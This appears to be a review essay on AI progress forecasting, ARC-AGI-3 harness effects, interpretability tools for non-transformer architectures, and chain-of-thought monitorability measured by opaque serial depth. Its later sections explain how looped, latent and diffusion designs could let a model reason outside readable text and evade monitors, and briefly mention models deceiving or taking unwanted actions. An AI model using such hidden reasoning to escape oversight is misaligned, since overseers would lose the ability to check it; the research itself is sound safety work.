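A straight line on METR's chart also depends on how the chart measures difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes a person. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If a new architecture arrived while models' horizons were in that 2-to-30-minute range, it could be credited with a large gain that almost any improvement would have produced.

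The long end of the scale is also weak, because METR's January update (2026) included measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimates for the rest.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that the benchmark tasks are much tidier than real work. Naam compared time horizons derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index with figures OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the derived horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that the gap was widening, so dividing the benchmark trend by a constant wouldn't correct for it.

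A trend can also change because AI speeds up research. METR's evaluators had unusual access to Anthropic for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they estimated that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research. Outsiders can't check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the estimate is right, a trend from earlier years may understate how quickly researchers will find and test new architectures.

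### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

GPT-6 Astra reportedly loops part of its network, and Raschka cites a score of 99.9% for it on ARC-AGI-3, compared with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both scores are genuine, but they come from different test conditions, so the increase is weaker evidence that a change of architecture can break a trend than it appears.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games on a coloured grid. The model isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work them out by making moves. The score compares the number of moves the model needs with the number people needed, and 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. A program called a harness connects the model to the game, sends it each new grid and controls how much of its earlier work the model keeps.

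OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of the model, Sol, after every move and kept only the moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction to summarise old material instead of deleting it. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens.

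Independent researchers Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness, Schema, has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan. Sol scored 95.35% this way with unchanged weights. When a game's score was below 80, they reran it at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which somewhat inflates the total.

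In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested Astra on unpublished games known as the semi-private set. It used a Standard harness, which carries forward the notes a model chooses to keep, and a Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compacts long histories. The table's GPT-5.5 score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

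| Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Semi-private | Official | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Official | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Official | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's, with reasoning kept | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Schema | 95.35% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

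The fairest comparisons are 7.8% with Astra's 62.7%, where neither model keeps its full reasoning, and 38.3% with Astra's 99.9%, where both do. Astra leads by 55 and 62 points, so it is much better at these games. Switching from the Standard harness to the adapter also raised Astra's score from 54.8% to 99.9%, with the same weights and the same "high" reasoning setting. ARC Prize told The Decoder that it uses a standard setup to keep comparisons between companies fair, while OpenAI argues that a test should match the way people use its models. Both positions are reasonable, but a forecaster shouldn't plot scores from the two setups on the same trend line.

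Astra's rise also looks less abrupt when measured in the odds of success, p/(1 − p). The best verified score was 0.51% when the benchmark launched in March 2026 and 7.8% in July. That increase is tiny in percentage points next to the one that followed, but the odds rose about 16-fold from March to July and about 20-fold from July to September (based on the 62.7% from the Standard harness). Progress still sped up, since the second increase took about half the time, but the trend had begun before Astra.

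### Why the jump can't be credited to looping

Looping is only one of the reported differences between Astra and Sol, and OpenAI credits changes in training. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned each game into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves. Schema made Sol do something similar from outside, so reinforcement learning could have taught Astra this habit without any change in architecture.

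To measure the effect of looping, OpenAI would need an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and leaves everything else alone. Because looping adds computation without adding parameters, it would have to train two unlooped versions of Astra, one matching Astra's number of parameters and the other its training compute. All three models would need the same data, the same reinforcement learning and the same test harness. Comparing them before and after reinforcement learning would show whether looping helps by itself or only makes that training more effective. OpenAI has published no such comparison. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* points out that released models differ in data, training recipe and scale as well as architecture, so comparing them can't establish what the architecture caused.

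Results on other tests don't suggest a general leap either. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives Astra and Sol the same score of 61 on its broad Intelligence Index. On its coding index, Astra scored only two points higher than Sol but used a third as many tokens. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI reports 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for Sol. These gaps should be larger if looping improved every kind of reasoning as much as the ARC-AGI-3 score suggests. Astra may use fewer tokens because loops replace some written reasoning, but training a model to be brief could have the same effect.

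Other systems have also caught up. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December Claude Fable 5.2 led on the Standard harness with 81.2%, ahead of the newer GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard using an open Qwen model on a single GPU. The agent kept confirmed rules and useful scripts in files, and Frieder credits the result to many choices in design, inference and training. Marcus (2026) writes in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that not knowing how Astra works makes it harder to judge what it can and can't do elsewhere.

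### What small experiments can predict

Before paying for a large run, a developer can train small models of the new design at several sizes and fit a curve to show how loss changes with size. Simple tests of recall or state tracking can expose weaknesses that come from the architecture itself. The developer can also hold back the largest of these small models and check whether the others predict its score.

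Training the same small model several times is worthwhile because a single run can mislead. In one experiment in *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, a hybrid network passed a task combining retrieval and tracking in every run, while a purely recurrent network passed in only one. The recurrent network could evidently represent a solution, but training seldom found it. A developer who ran only the successful case would have concluded that the two designs were equally good. The researchers had also recorded their predictions beforehand, and one effect went in the opposite direction to the one they predicted, which shows the risk of reasoning from theory alone.

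Tests of small models are much less informative about abilities the models barely have. Suppose one design solves 1% of hard problems and another solves 2%. On a test of 500 problems, they will solve about 5 and 10, with typical random variation of 2 and 3, so the twofold advantage is hard to tell from luck. Measuring the probability each model gives to the correct solution provides a clearer signal than counting perfect answers, though it doesn't show whether the model could find that solution by itself.

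Small trials can miss some weaknesses that appear only in larger models, as MiniMax found with its hybrid models' multi-hop reasoning. They can also miss an advantage that grows with compute.

The largest gap in these forecasts concerns training after the initial run. A small model may solve too few hard problems for reinforcement learning to have any successes to reward, so the developer can't use it to learn how a new architecture will respond. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can learn over hundreds of moves, relying on its harness to remember them, which is even further beyond a small language model. The best available compromise is to train medium-sized models of both architectures, give them the same reinforcement learning and tools, and compare how quickly they improve. This costs far more than fitting a loss curve, and the developer still has to extrapolate the results to larger models.

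## Which interpretability tools work on architectures other than the standard transformer?

Interpretability researchers have developed and tested most of their methods on standard transformers, as Barez and colleagues note. Methods that work on a single internal vector have carried over to recurrent networks fairly well, at least in small models. Methods that rely on attention heads or feed-forward blocks need new versions when an architecture changes those parts.

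### Tools that need only a vector

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors. For example, to test whether a layer represents the truth of a statement, they collect the layer's vectors h for true and false statements and fit a direction w such that w · h tends to be larger for the true ones. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

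Steering changes the vector while the model runs. Researchers average a layer's vectors over examples of some behaviour, subtract the average over examples without it, and add the difference d to the layer's vector:

h ← h + m · d

The multiplier m sets the strength, and a negative m suppresses the behaviour. If the two sets of examples differ only in whether they ask for French or English, adding d can make the model answer in French.

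Activation patching copies a vector from one run of a model into another. Suppose a researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is", then replaces the vector at "Japan" in the second run with the vector at "France" from the first. If the answer changes from Tokyo to Paris, the copied vector contained the identity of the country.

A sparse autoencoder breaks a vector into features, which are patterns that correspond to concepts. Networks seem to represent more concepts than their vectors have entries, so a single entry often responds to several unrelated things. The autoencoder expands the vector into a much longer list of feature strengths f and then rebuilds the vector from that list:

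f = max(0, W₁h + b)

ĥ = W₂f

Training penalises both the difference between h and ĥ and the sum of the strengths, so only a few features are active at once. One feature might be active only on digits, and another only on legal language.

Two further tools show what the model would predict if it stopped early. The logit lens applies the network's final step to the vector from a middle layer, which gives probabilities for the next token. The tuned lens first adjusts the vector with a linear map that researchers train separately for each layer. Both rely on a residual stream, which Mamba and most other recent recurrent networks also have. DeepSeek's four parallel streams make these tools harder to apply, because a researcher has to decide which combination of streams to use as a layer's vector.

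### Tools built around transformer parts

An attention map shows how much weight each position gives to every earlier one. Linear recurrent layers never compute such weights, but researchers can sometimes recover something similar. In a Mamba-2 layer, which fades its state by a factor α at each token and then adds vkᵀ, the output at position t is

oₜ = Σₛ (αₛ₊₁ ⋯ αₜ)(kₛ · qₜ) vₛ

The coefficient of vₛ acts as token t's attention weight on token s, although it can be negative and the weights need not sum to one. Ameen Ali and colleagues derived hidden attention maps of this kind for Mamba.

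A circuit is a set of parts that together produce a behaviour, and the best-known example in transformers involves induction heads. If a text contains "Ms Okafor" and later "Ms" again, the model can predict "Okafor" with two attention heads. The first stores the preceding token at each position, so the position of "Okafor" holds a record of "Ms". At the second "Ms", the other head finds the position with that record and copies its token, "Okafor".

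Attribution graphs trace circuits made of features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* explains that feed-forward blocks are the main obstacle to this. A feature typically depends on a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so a circuit that includes them all is too large to understand. Researchers therefore replace each block with a transcoder, a substitute network that imitates the block with only a few features active at a time. They then fix the attention weights at their values for one prompt and calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer. Anthropic's researchers used such graphs to show that Claude Haiku 3.5 represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before it began the second line of a couplet.

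| Tool | What the network must have |
|---|---|
| Probe, sparse autoencoder | Vectors that researchers can read |
| Steering, activation patching | Vectors that researchers can read and change |
| Logit lens, tuned lens | Layers that add to a shared residual stream |
| Attention map, induction-head analysis | Attention heads, or weights that play the same role |
| Attribution graph | Feed-forward blocks that transcoders can imitate, and attention weights to hold fixed |

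### Tests on Mamba and RWKV

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried steering, the tuned lens and probes on Mamba and on RWKV, a recurrent network based on linear attention. For steering, they used two-choice questions about seven behaviours. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang.

The most closely matched models were a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba and BTLM, a 3-billion-parameter transformer trained on the same text. Steering changed Mamba's probability of showing a behaviour by at most 0.15 and BTLM's by at most 0.2. For some behaviours, such as sycophancy, it had almost no effect on either model. At 7 billion parameters, RWKV responded less strongly than Llama 2 for several behaviours but more consistently across layers. So steering did transfer to Mamba and RWKV, though its effect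 was fairly weak even on transformers.

Paulo and colleagues also steered the recurrent state, which a standard transformer doesn't have. They asked RWKV for a story about dogs and added a "French minus English" difference to its state once, before the reply began. The model wrote the story in French. Ordinary steering requires adding the vector again at every token. Combining the two methods changed behaviour only slightly more than using one alone, perhaps because a change to the residual stream already affects the state.

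The tuned lens worked much as it does in transformers, and its predictions improved steadily from layer to layer. In Mamba's first layers it returned the input token instead of predicting the next one, mainly because these Mamba models use the same matrix to represent tokens at the input and the output, rather than because of recurrence.

For the probe test, the researchers fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name "Alice" and wrongly when it contained "Bob". They trained probes only on easy questions with Alice, then tested them on hard questions with Bob. The probes on Mamba had an AUROC above 70%, and the results for BTLM were similar. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 50%. A probe can therefore recover a correct answer that a recurrent network represents but doesn't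 output, although a model that answers wrongly whenever a prompt contains a particular name is a much simpler case than one that deceives in unexpected situations.

### Do different architectures learn the same features?

A catalogue of a transformer's features would be more valuable if it also described other networks. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia-160M, a 12-layer transformer, with Mamba-130M, a 24-layer model that uses the same tokens and was trained on the same text. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features after every layer of both models, then ran a million tokens through the models. For each Pythia feature, they looked for the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most closely.

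| What they compared with Pythia-160M | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba-130M | 0.74 |
| Another Pythia, trained from a different random start | 0.76 |
| The same Pythia, with retrained autoencoders | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture therefore lowered the match by only 0.02 more than retraining the same architecture did. Even the last comparison, which involves a single model, falls well short of 1, so much of the mismatch comes from the autoencoders. Individual neurons hardly matched at all between the two architectures. Matching features appeared at similar relative depths. For example, a feature in Pythia's sixth layer usually had its counterpart around Mamba's twelfth.

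The best matches were mostly simple features, such as those active on a single word, a suffix or a punctuation mark. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. So the study is good evidence that small models share simple features, but much weaker evidence about abstract concepts such as honesty or planning, which matter more for safety.

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, reached a stronger conclusion with a weaker method. They compared features from Mamba-130m and Pythia-70m on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They scored each pair by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is. They report that 99.98% of Mamba's features align with a Pythia feature. But they chose 0.35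 as the threshold for alignment after seeing that the best scores ranged only from 0.23 to 0.41. Even at 0.41, only one of the two features is active on 59% of the tokens where either is. The study also has no baseline score for unrelated features.

Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba's limited memory forces it to combine unrelated formatting details in one feature. Their evidence is a single pair of matched features, in which the Mamba feature responded to slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and capital letters in a foreign phrase, while the Pythia feature responded only to line breaks after times in tables. However, Pythia's autoencoder had 32,768 features and Mamba's only 12,288, and an autoencoder with fewer features tends to merge concepts anyway. Both autoencoders also read the residual stream, which doesn't directly show how crowded Mamba's recurrent state is.

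Wang and colleagues found that Mamba's circuit for repeating earlier text resembles induction heads, except that Mamba often writes information about a token into its state one position later. A small convolution causes this delay by mixing neighbouring tokens before they reach the state. Researchers who removed only the write at the token's own position could therefore wrongly conclude that the layer had never stored the token.

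### Looking inside the recurrent state

The residual stream shows what a recurrent layer retrieves for the current token, but not everything the layer has stored. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small hybrid model, each Gated DeltaNet layer has 16 heads, and each head stores a matrix of 16,384 numbers. That is about 262,000 numbers per layer, all of which can change with every token.

*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) gives each sparse autoencoder feature the same form as a single write to the state matrix. Each write adds a multiple of vkᵀ to the state, and each feature is likewise the product of two vectors, vᵢwᵢᵀ, which needs only 256 numbers. An ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the whole matrix would need 16,384 numbers per feature, and each feature might mix several writes.

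To test these features, Young waited until the autoencoder marked one as active at a token, then replaced the layer's actual write with that feature, at the strength the autoencoder assigned, and let the model continue. The table shows how far this moved the model's predictions, compared with deleting the write or inserting a random feature. The changes are measured in KL divergence, which is 0 when the predictions don't change.

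| Layer | Learned feature | Deleted write | Random feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 |
| 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 |
| 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 |

Replacing the write with the learned feature worked better than deleting it at 92.4% of the 4,851 positions tested, but deletion is a weak baseline. In layers 1 and 17, the replacement still disturbed the predictions roughly 70% as much as deletion did, so the feature is only a rough substitute there.

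Because the state changes by a known rule, Young could also predict how a small addition to it would affect a later token. If someone adds vᵢwᵢᵀ to the state, the change in that token's score is approximately

Δ ≈ G · (wᵢ · q) · (vᵢ · u)

Here G is the product of all the forget factors α since the addition, q is the current query, and u is the output layer's vector for the token. Suppose 20 tokens have passed with α = 0.95, wᵢ · q is 0.5 and vᵢ · u is 2. Then G is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, and the token's score rises by 0.36, which increases its odds by about 43%. In tests on eight features, the formula typically explained 98% of the variation in the measured effects. The formula works well when later keys point in different directions from wᵢ, because the layer then erases little of the addition.

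Young also used the formula to steer the model. Writing a chosen direction into the state at three consecutive tokens, at three times the usual strength, made tokens the model had ranked between 100th and 1,000th appear in every continuation, up from a third of continuations before.

The results were weaker in larger models. The replacement test did no better than chance on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, which Young attributes to the training objective. The features also resembled the layer's real writes less as models grew, with typical cosine similarity falling from 0.26 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.09 at 27 billion. When Young retrained the autoencoder from another random start, fewer than 1% of individual features reappeared. On a small Mamba-2 model, replacement worked at 88% of positions, but the formula and the steering method did not work. Researchers can therefore use WriteSAE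 to experiment on the state, but they can't yet rely on it to list what the state contains.

Engineers have already moved recurrent states between much larger models. In *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models*, Rasymas (2026) transferred a conversation from one model to another without making the second model reread it. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.8-27B are both Gated DeltaNet hybrids. Copying the states between them with a mathematical correction let the second model do as well as if it had read the text itself, except that it inherited some refusals. For the compressed vectors of latent attention, a linear map applied to each token was nearly enough, but recall of exact details was only 0.09. Also recovering each token's identity from the first layer's vectors raised recall to 0.99.

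Rasymas was trying to save computation, but the work also shows that researchers can extract these states from hybrid models with tens of billions of parameters, change them and put them back, which interpretability methods such as patching and steering require. The transfer works without anyone knowing what a given part of the state means.

### What routing adds

In a mixture-of-experts model, a probe or a sparse autoencoder can read the residual stream as it would in a standard transformer, because the experts' combined output goes into the same stream. Patching is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues point out that changing a vector in one layer may also change which experts later layers select, so the effect on the answer can come from both the changed vector and the different experts.

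Suppose a patch in layer 10 of a mixture-of-experts model raises the score of the correct answer by 2. A researcher could repeat the patch while forcing all later layers to use the same experts as in the run without the patch. If the score then rises by only 0.5, most of the effect depended on the change of experts. Steering vectors need the same check, because a slightly stronger vector might activate a new expert and change the model's behaviour abruptly.

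Mixture-of-experts layers also give researchers more possible circuits to search. Each layer of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash picks six of 384 routed experts, which allows about 4.3 trillion combinations. To build an attribution graph, researchers would have to either train a transcoder to imitate the router and all the experts together, or train one for each expert and treat the selection as fixed. The second approach can explain what the chosen experts did, but not why the router chose them.

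These arguments are based on how the architecture works, and Barez and colleagues cite no experiment that measures how often rerouting misleads researchers. Cammarata makes a more hopeful claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata presents this view as a working hypothesis. The open models of that size listed earlier are all mixtures of experts, so if the claim holds for them, routing doesn't prevent researchers from understanding the neurons inside an expert.

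### When the same layer runs many times

A looped transformer runs some of its layers repeatedly, so the same part of the network can perform different steps of the computation. An attention head in the loop might find a number on its first pass and copy the result of an addition on its tenth. A circuit diagram therefore has to label each part with the pass in which it acts. The looped model Huginn has eight layers, but with 32 loops it applies 132 in sequence. If each application can influence all later ones, there are 132 × 131 / 2, or 8,646, possible connections between layers, compared with 28 in an ordinary eight-layer model.

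Some common experiments also measure something different in a looped model. Researchers often test a component by switching it off, but disabling a head's weights in a looped model removes the head from every pass at once. To learn when the head matters, they have to suppress its output in one pass at a time. Huginn also starts each token's state from random noise, so anyone who patches a vector from one run into another should use the same noise in both. Otherwise, part of the measured effect may come from the noise.

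Sharing weights could also make analysis easier, because there are fewer distinct weights to study. A sparse autoencoder trained on one pass might also work on others, if the model represents concepts the same way in every pass. Existing experiments give little support for these hopes. The study of Huginn on school mathematics, described earlier, found little sign of step-by-step reasoning in its hidden states. Either the reasoning wasn't there or the tools couldn't detect it. Barez and colleagues' section on architectures beyond the standard transformer covers recurrent, diffusion and mixture-of-experts models, but not looped ones.

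Diffusion models pose a more practical problem, because many experiments measure a change inside a network by its effect on the next token, such as whether the model starts its answer with "yes" or "no". As Barez and colleagues note, a diffusion model predicts many positions together and can revise them, so researchers need another measure, such as the probability of the finished answer, and have to decide which pass to intervene in.

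### From complete explanations to readable text

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain neural networks fully by breaking them into understandable components and describing how they interact. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its aims include detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted actions. Anthropic's researchers have built several tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, which could help with both.

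Lindsey's reasons concern safety rather than architecture. Models have taken unwanted actions that someone has to investigate, and they are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier. Cammarata is more optimistic about the original goal and argues that researchers should study a network's neurons directly instead of training a second model to untangle them.

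The most literal translation tool is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It uses two adapted copies of the model under study. The first receives a vector from the residual stream in place of a token and writes a description of it. The second is trained to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards descriptions that allow more accurate reconstruction. To keep the descriptions readable, the researchers first train both copies on text summaries and penalise the first copy for drifting too far.

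The rebuilt vectors account for 60 to 80% of the variation in the originals, so the descriptions leave out a good deal. They also contain invented details, so a description of a text about a royal dynasty may name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens and check them with other methods.

One check used the couplet about a rabbit. After the first line, the description for Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse and turned both versions back into vectors. Steering the model with the difference between the vectors changed the rhyme about half the time. In another case, an early version of the model answered an English prompt in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, which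 led the team to find training examples that paired translated English prompts with untranslated foreign answers.

The Jacobian lens takes fewer resources to use and produces single words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words. For each layer, researchers calculate how a small change in the residual stream would alter the final layer's vector, then average the result over many positions to get a matrix J. They multiply a vector by J and apply the model's output step to get a list of tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the average by sorting the vectors into clusters and discarding those that give poor results.

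The autoencoder needs a vector and a copy of the model that can accept one as input. The lens needs only derivatives, which any network trained by backpropagation can supply. Neither tool has to identify attention heads, neurons or circuits, so both should run on hybrids and mixtures of experts with few changes. Some practical evidence supports this. Ayonrinde and Lindsey link to a demonstration of their lens on Qwen3.6-27B, which is probably a Gated DeltaNet hybrid, since the 3.5 and 3.8 versions of that size are. In *J-space, open models*, Elie applied the original lens to open models, including a mixture of experts, in informal experiments that an AI agent ran almost by itself.

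A tool that runs on an architecture may still give inaccurate readings on it. The main tests of the natural language autoencoder used three Claude models, whose architectures Anthropic doesn't publish, so we can't tell from them whether accuracy depends on the design. In a mixture-of-experts model, the Jacobian lens would miss effects that depend on a change of expert, because its derivatives are calculated with the router's choice of experts held fixed. In a looped model, researchers would have to decide which pass to read, and a tool trained on one pass might misread another.

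Recurrent layers may cause the most trouble, because both tools read the residual stream, and a recurrent layer can keep a fact in its state for thousands of tokens without the fact appearing in that stream. Researchers could test this by hiding a fact in a long document, using a probe to confirm that the state holds it, and checking whether the text descriptions mention it before anyone asks the model about it.

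## Will models still need to reason in readable text?

Developers often look for unwanted behaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, usually with the help of a second model. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that this can work far better than watching only the model's actions and answers. A model's monitorability is how well an observer can detect relevant properties of its behaviour this way.

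In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) gives two reasons why monitoring a model's chain of thought works. Transformers have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks, and models have trouble leaving information out of it even when told to. The first reason comes from the architecture, because a standard transformer must write tokens to perform more sequential steps than its layers provide. Looped transformers, latent reasoning and hidden vectors passed from token to token all loosen this constraint, but by very different amounts.

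### Measuring the hidden steps

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, March 2026) introduced a way to measure the constraint. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations that a model can perform without passing through something people can read.

Depth here is the number of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, along the longest path through the network. Operations that can run at the same time count as one step. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because a machine can add two pairs at once and then add the results. For example, a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output has a depth of 9. The first hidden layer needs two steps, a multiplication and the nonlinear function. The second needs four, because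 each unit also has to add four products. The output needs three.

The depth count restarts at every readable point. In a standard transformer, these are the prompt and the written tokens, so a long answer has no more depth than its last token. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of 11,322 + 20 log₂ T for a text of T tokens. Making the text 128 times as long, from 1,024 to 131,072 tokens, raises the depth only from 11,522 to 11,662, or about 1%.

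The table uses this model's depth as the depth of one pass and estimates what other designs of the same size would have.

| Design | Passes without readable text in between | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 1 | 12,000 |
| Looped transformer that runs the whole network twice | 2 | 23,000 |
| COCONUT with 100 continuous thoughts | 100 | 1.2 million |
| Full-bandwidth transformer writing 10,000 tokens | 10,000 | 117 million |

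The full-bandwidth figure is so high because the hidden vector bypasses the written tokens. A model that stored hidden vectors in a permanent memory and built on them in later conversations would have no fixed limit. These numbers measure how much hidden reasoning a model could do, and it may do very little.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bound for recurrent networks grows with the length of the text, because the state passes from token to token. This is right for an LSTM, but Sheffield and colleagues point out that Mamba and DeltaNet layers need far fewer sequential steps, because an equivalent calculation can run their updates in parallel. Hybrids such as Kimi K3 therefore have only moderately more depth than comparable transformers. This parallelism makes the layers quick to train, but it also limits how much step-by-step work they can do outside the readable text.

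All such figures are upper bounds, since nobody can search every equivalent calculation for the shortest one. Google DeepMind's automatic calculator takes a few seconds, but its results for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than those from careful hand calculations. Comparisons between different kinds of models are even less reliable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concluded from a 28-layer test model that mixtures of experts probably have less depth than dense models. But Engels and colleagues, using the same calculator, got a depth of 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 and 13,750 for the larger dense version.

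### Which points count as readable

The result depends heavily on which points in the network count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide, both of which require judgement. Researchers can test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the information at a given point, or ask whether training pushed that information to resemble human writing.

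In September 2026, Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, proposed a more specific rule, which they set out in full in a November paper. A point counts as readable only under these conditions:

- Pre-training taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images.
- The model can output only tokens that got their meaning from that training, apart from a few markers with a known function.
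- Developers have not changed the model so that it treats the tokens as some other kind of data.

Training also must not send gradients back through the point, because many small adjustments could then give the tokens a meaning that no person would recognise. Sheffield and colleagues call the depth between such points NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth.

COCONUT fails this test because its continuous thoughts are not tokens. A model that reasons in newly invented tokens also fails, because those tokens never had a human meaning. A diffusion model such as LLaDA passes, since only ordinary tokens and masks move between steps. A model counts as deep if it updates its weights by backpropagation while answering, because the weights can carry hidden information between steps.

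A developer can apply the rule before training, using only the planned architecture, the training recipe and how the finished model will run. Direct tests of monitorability need a trained model, so they can only be run after the developer has paid for training.

However, the measure doesn't capture most of what training later does to the text. Reinforcement learning may garble a chain of thought without changing the NLS depth, which also stays the same if a model learns to do several formerly written steps in one pass. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because legibility is much harder to define, and they recommend using NLS depth alongside direct tests. They also acknowledge that the measure overstates the depth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose longest chain includes many tiny calculations, and that it doesn't capture when deeply recurrent models switch from text to hidden vectors to communicate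 with one another.

No open model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000, and that maximum has grown slowly, so doubling it by looping layers would match years of ordinary growth. But a looped model isn't necessarily deeper than an ordinary one, since 60 layers that run twice have about the same depth as 120 separate layers. A limit on depth would therefore allow some harmless designs that a rule against looping would forbid.

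### Testing DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma is a good test of these definitions because each refinement pass gives the next one both ordinary tokens and vectors of soft guesses, which nobody can read directly. Engels and colleagues calculated the depth twice, once treating these vectors as readable and once not.

| Model | Depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1× |
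| DiffusionGemma, states between passes unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6× |
| DiffusionGemma, states between passes readable | 23,571 | 1.1× |

The middle row assumes the maximum of 48 passes. With the usual 12 to 16 passes, the depth would be about seven to ten times Gemma 4's.

To find out which row describes the model better, Engels and colleagues limited the information the soft guesses could carry. One version of the experiment kept only the eight most likely tokens at each position, and another kept only tokens with a probability above 3%. All other tokens received the same value, which erased any information in their relative probabilities. Under both limits, the model did as well as before on tests of programming, competition mathematics and advanced science, so it evidently doesn't need the rest of the vector for such work.

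A short list of tokens could still be a code that nobody understands. The researchers therefore ran the model on 800 user prompts and compared the tokens in the soft guesses with the final text. With the 3% threshold, more than 85% of the tokens, even in the earliest passes, matched or closely resembled a token within ten positions in the final text. The definition of resemblance was generous, since it included the 50 nearest neighbours of each final token, but over 21 positions that makes about 1,050 tokens out of a vocabulary of 262,000, so random tokens would seldom match.

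The results were less clear with the eight most likely tokens. In late passes, many of these tokens had no visible connection to the text. By then the model usually gave its top token a high probability, so the other seven were probably noise, but Engels and colleagues could not rule out that they carried hidden reasoning.

Even when people can read each intermediate state, they also may not be able to follow how the model got from one to the next. In one test, DiffusionGemma had to continue a number sequence and replace any final digit 3 with the word "Gold". It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the following numbers, and only then replaced it. Someone who saw only the finished text would miss a step the model had relied on.

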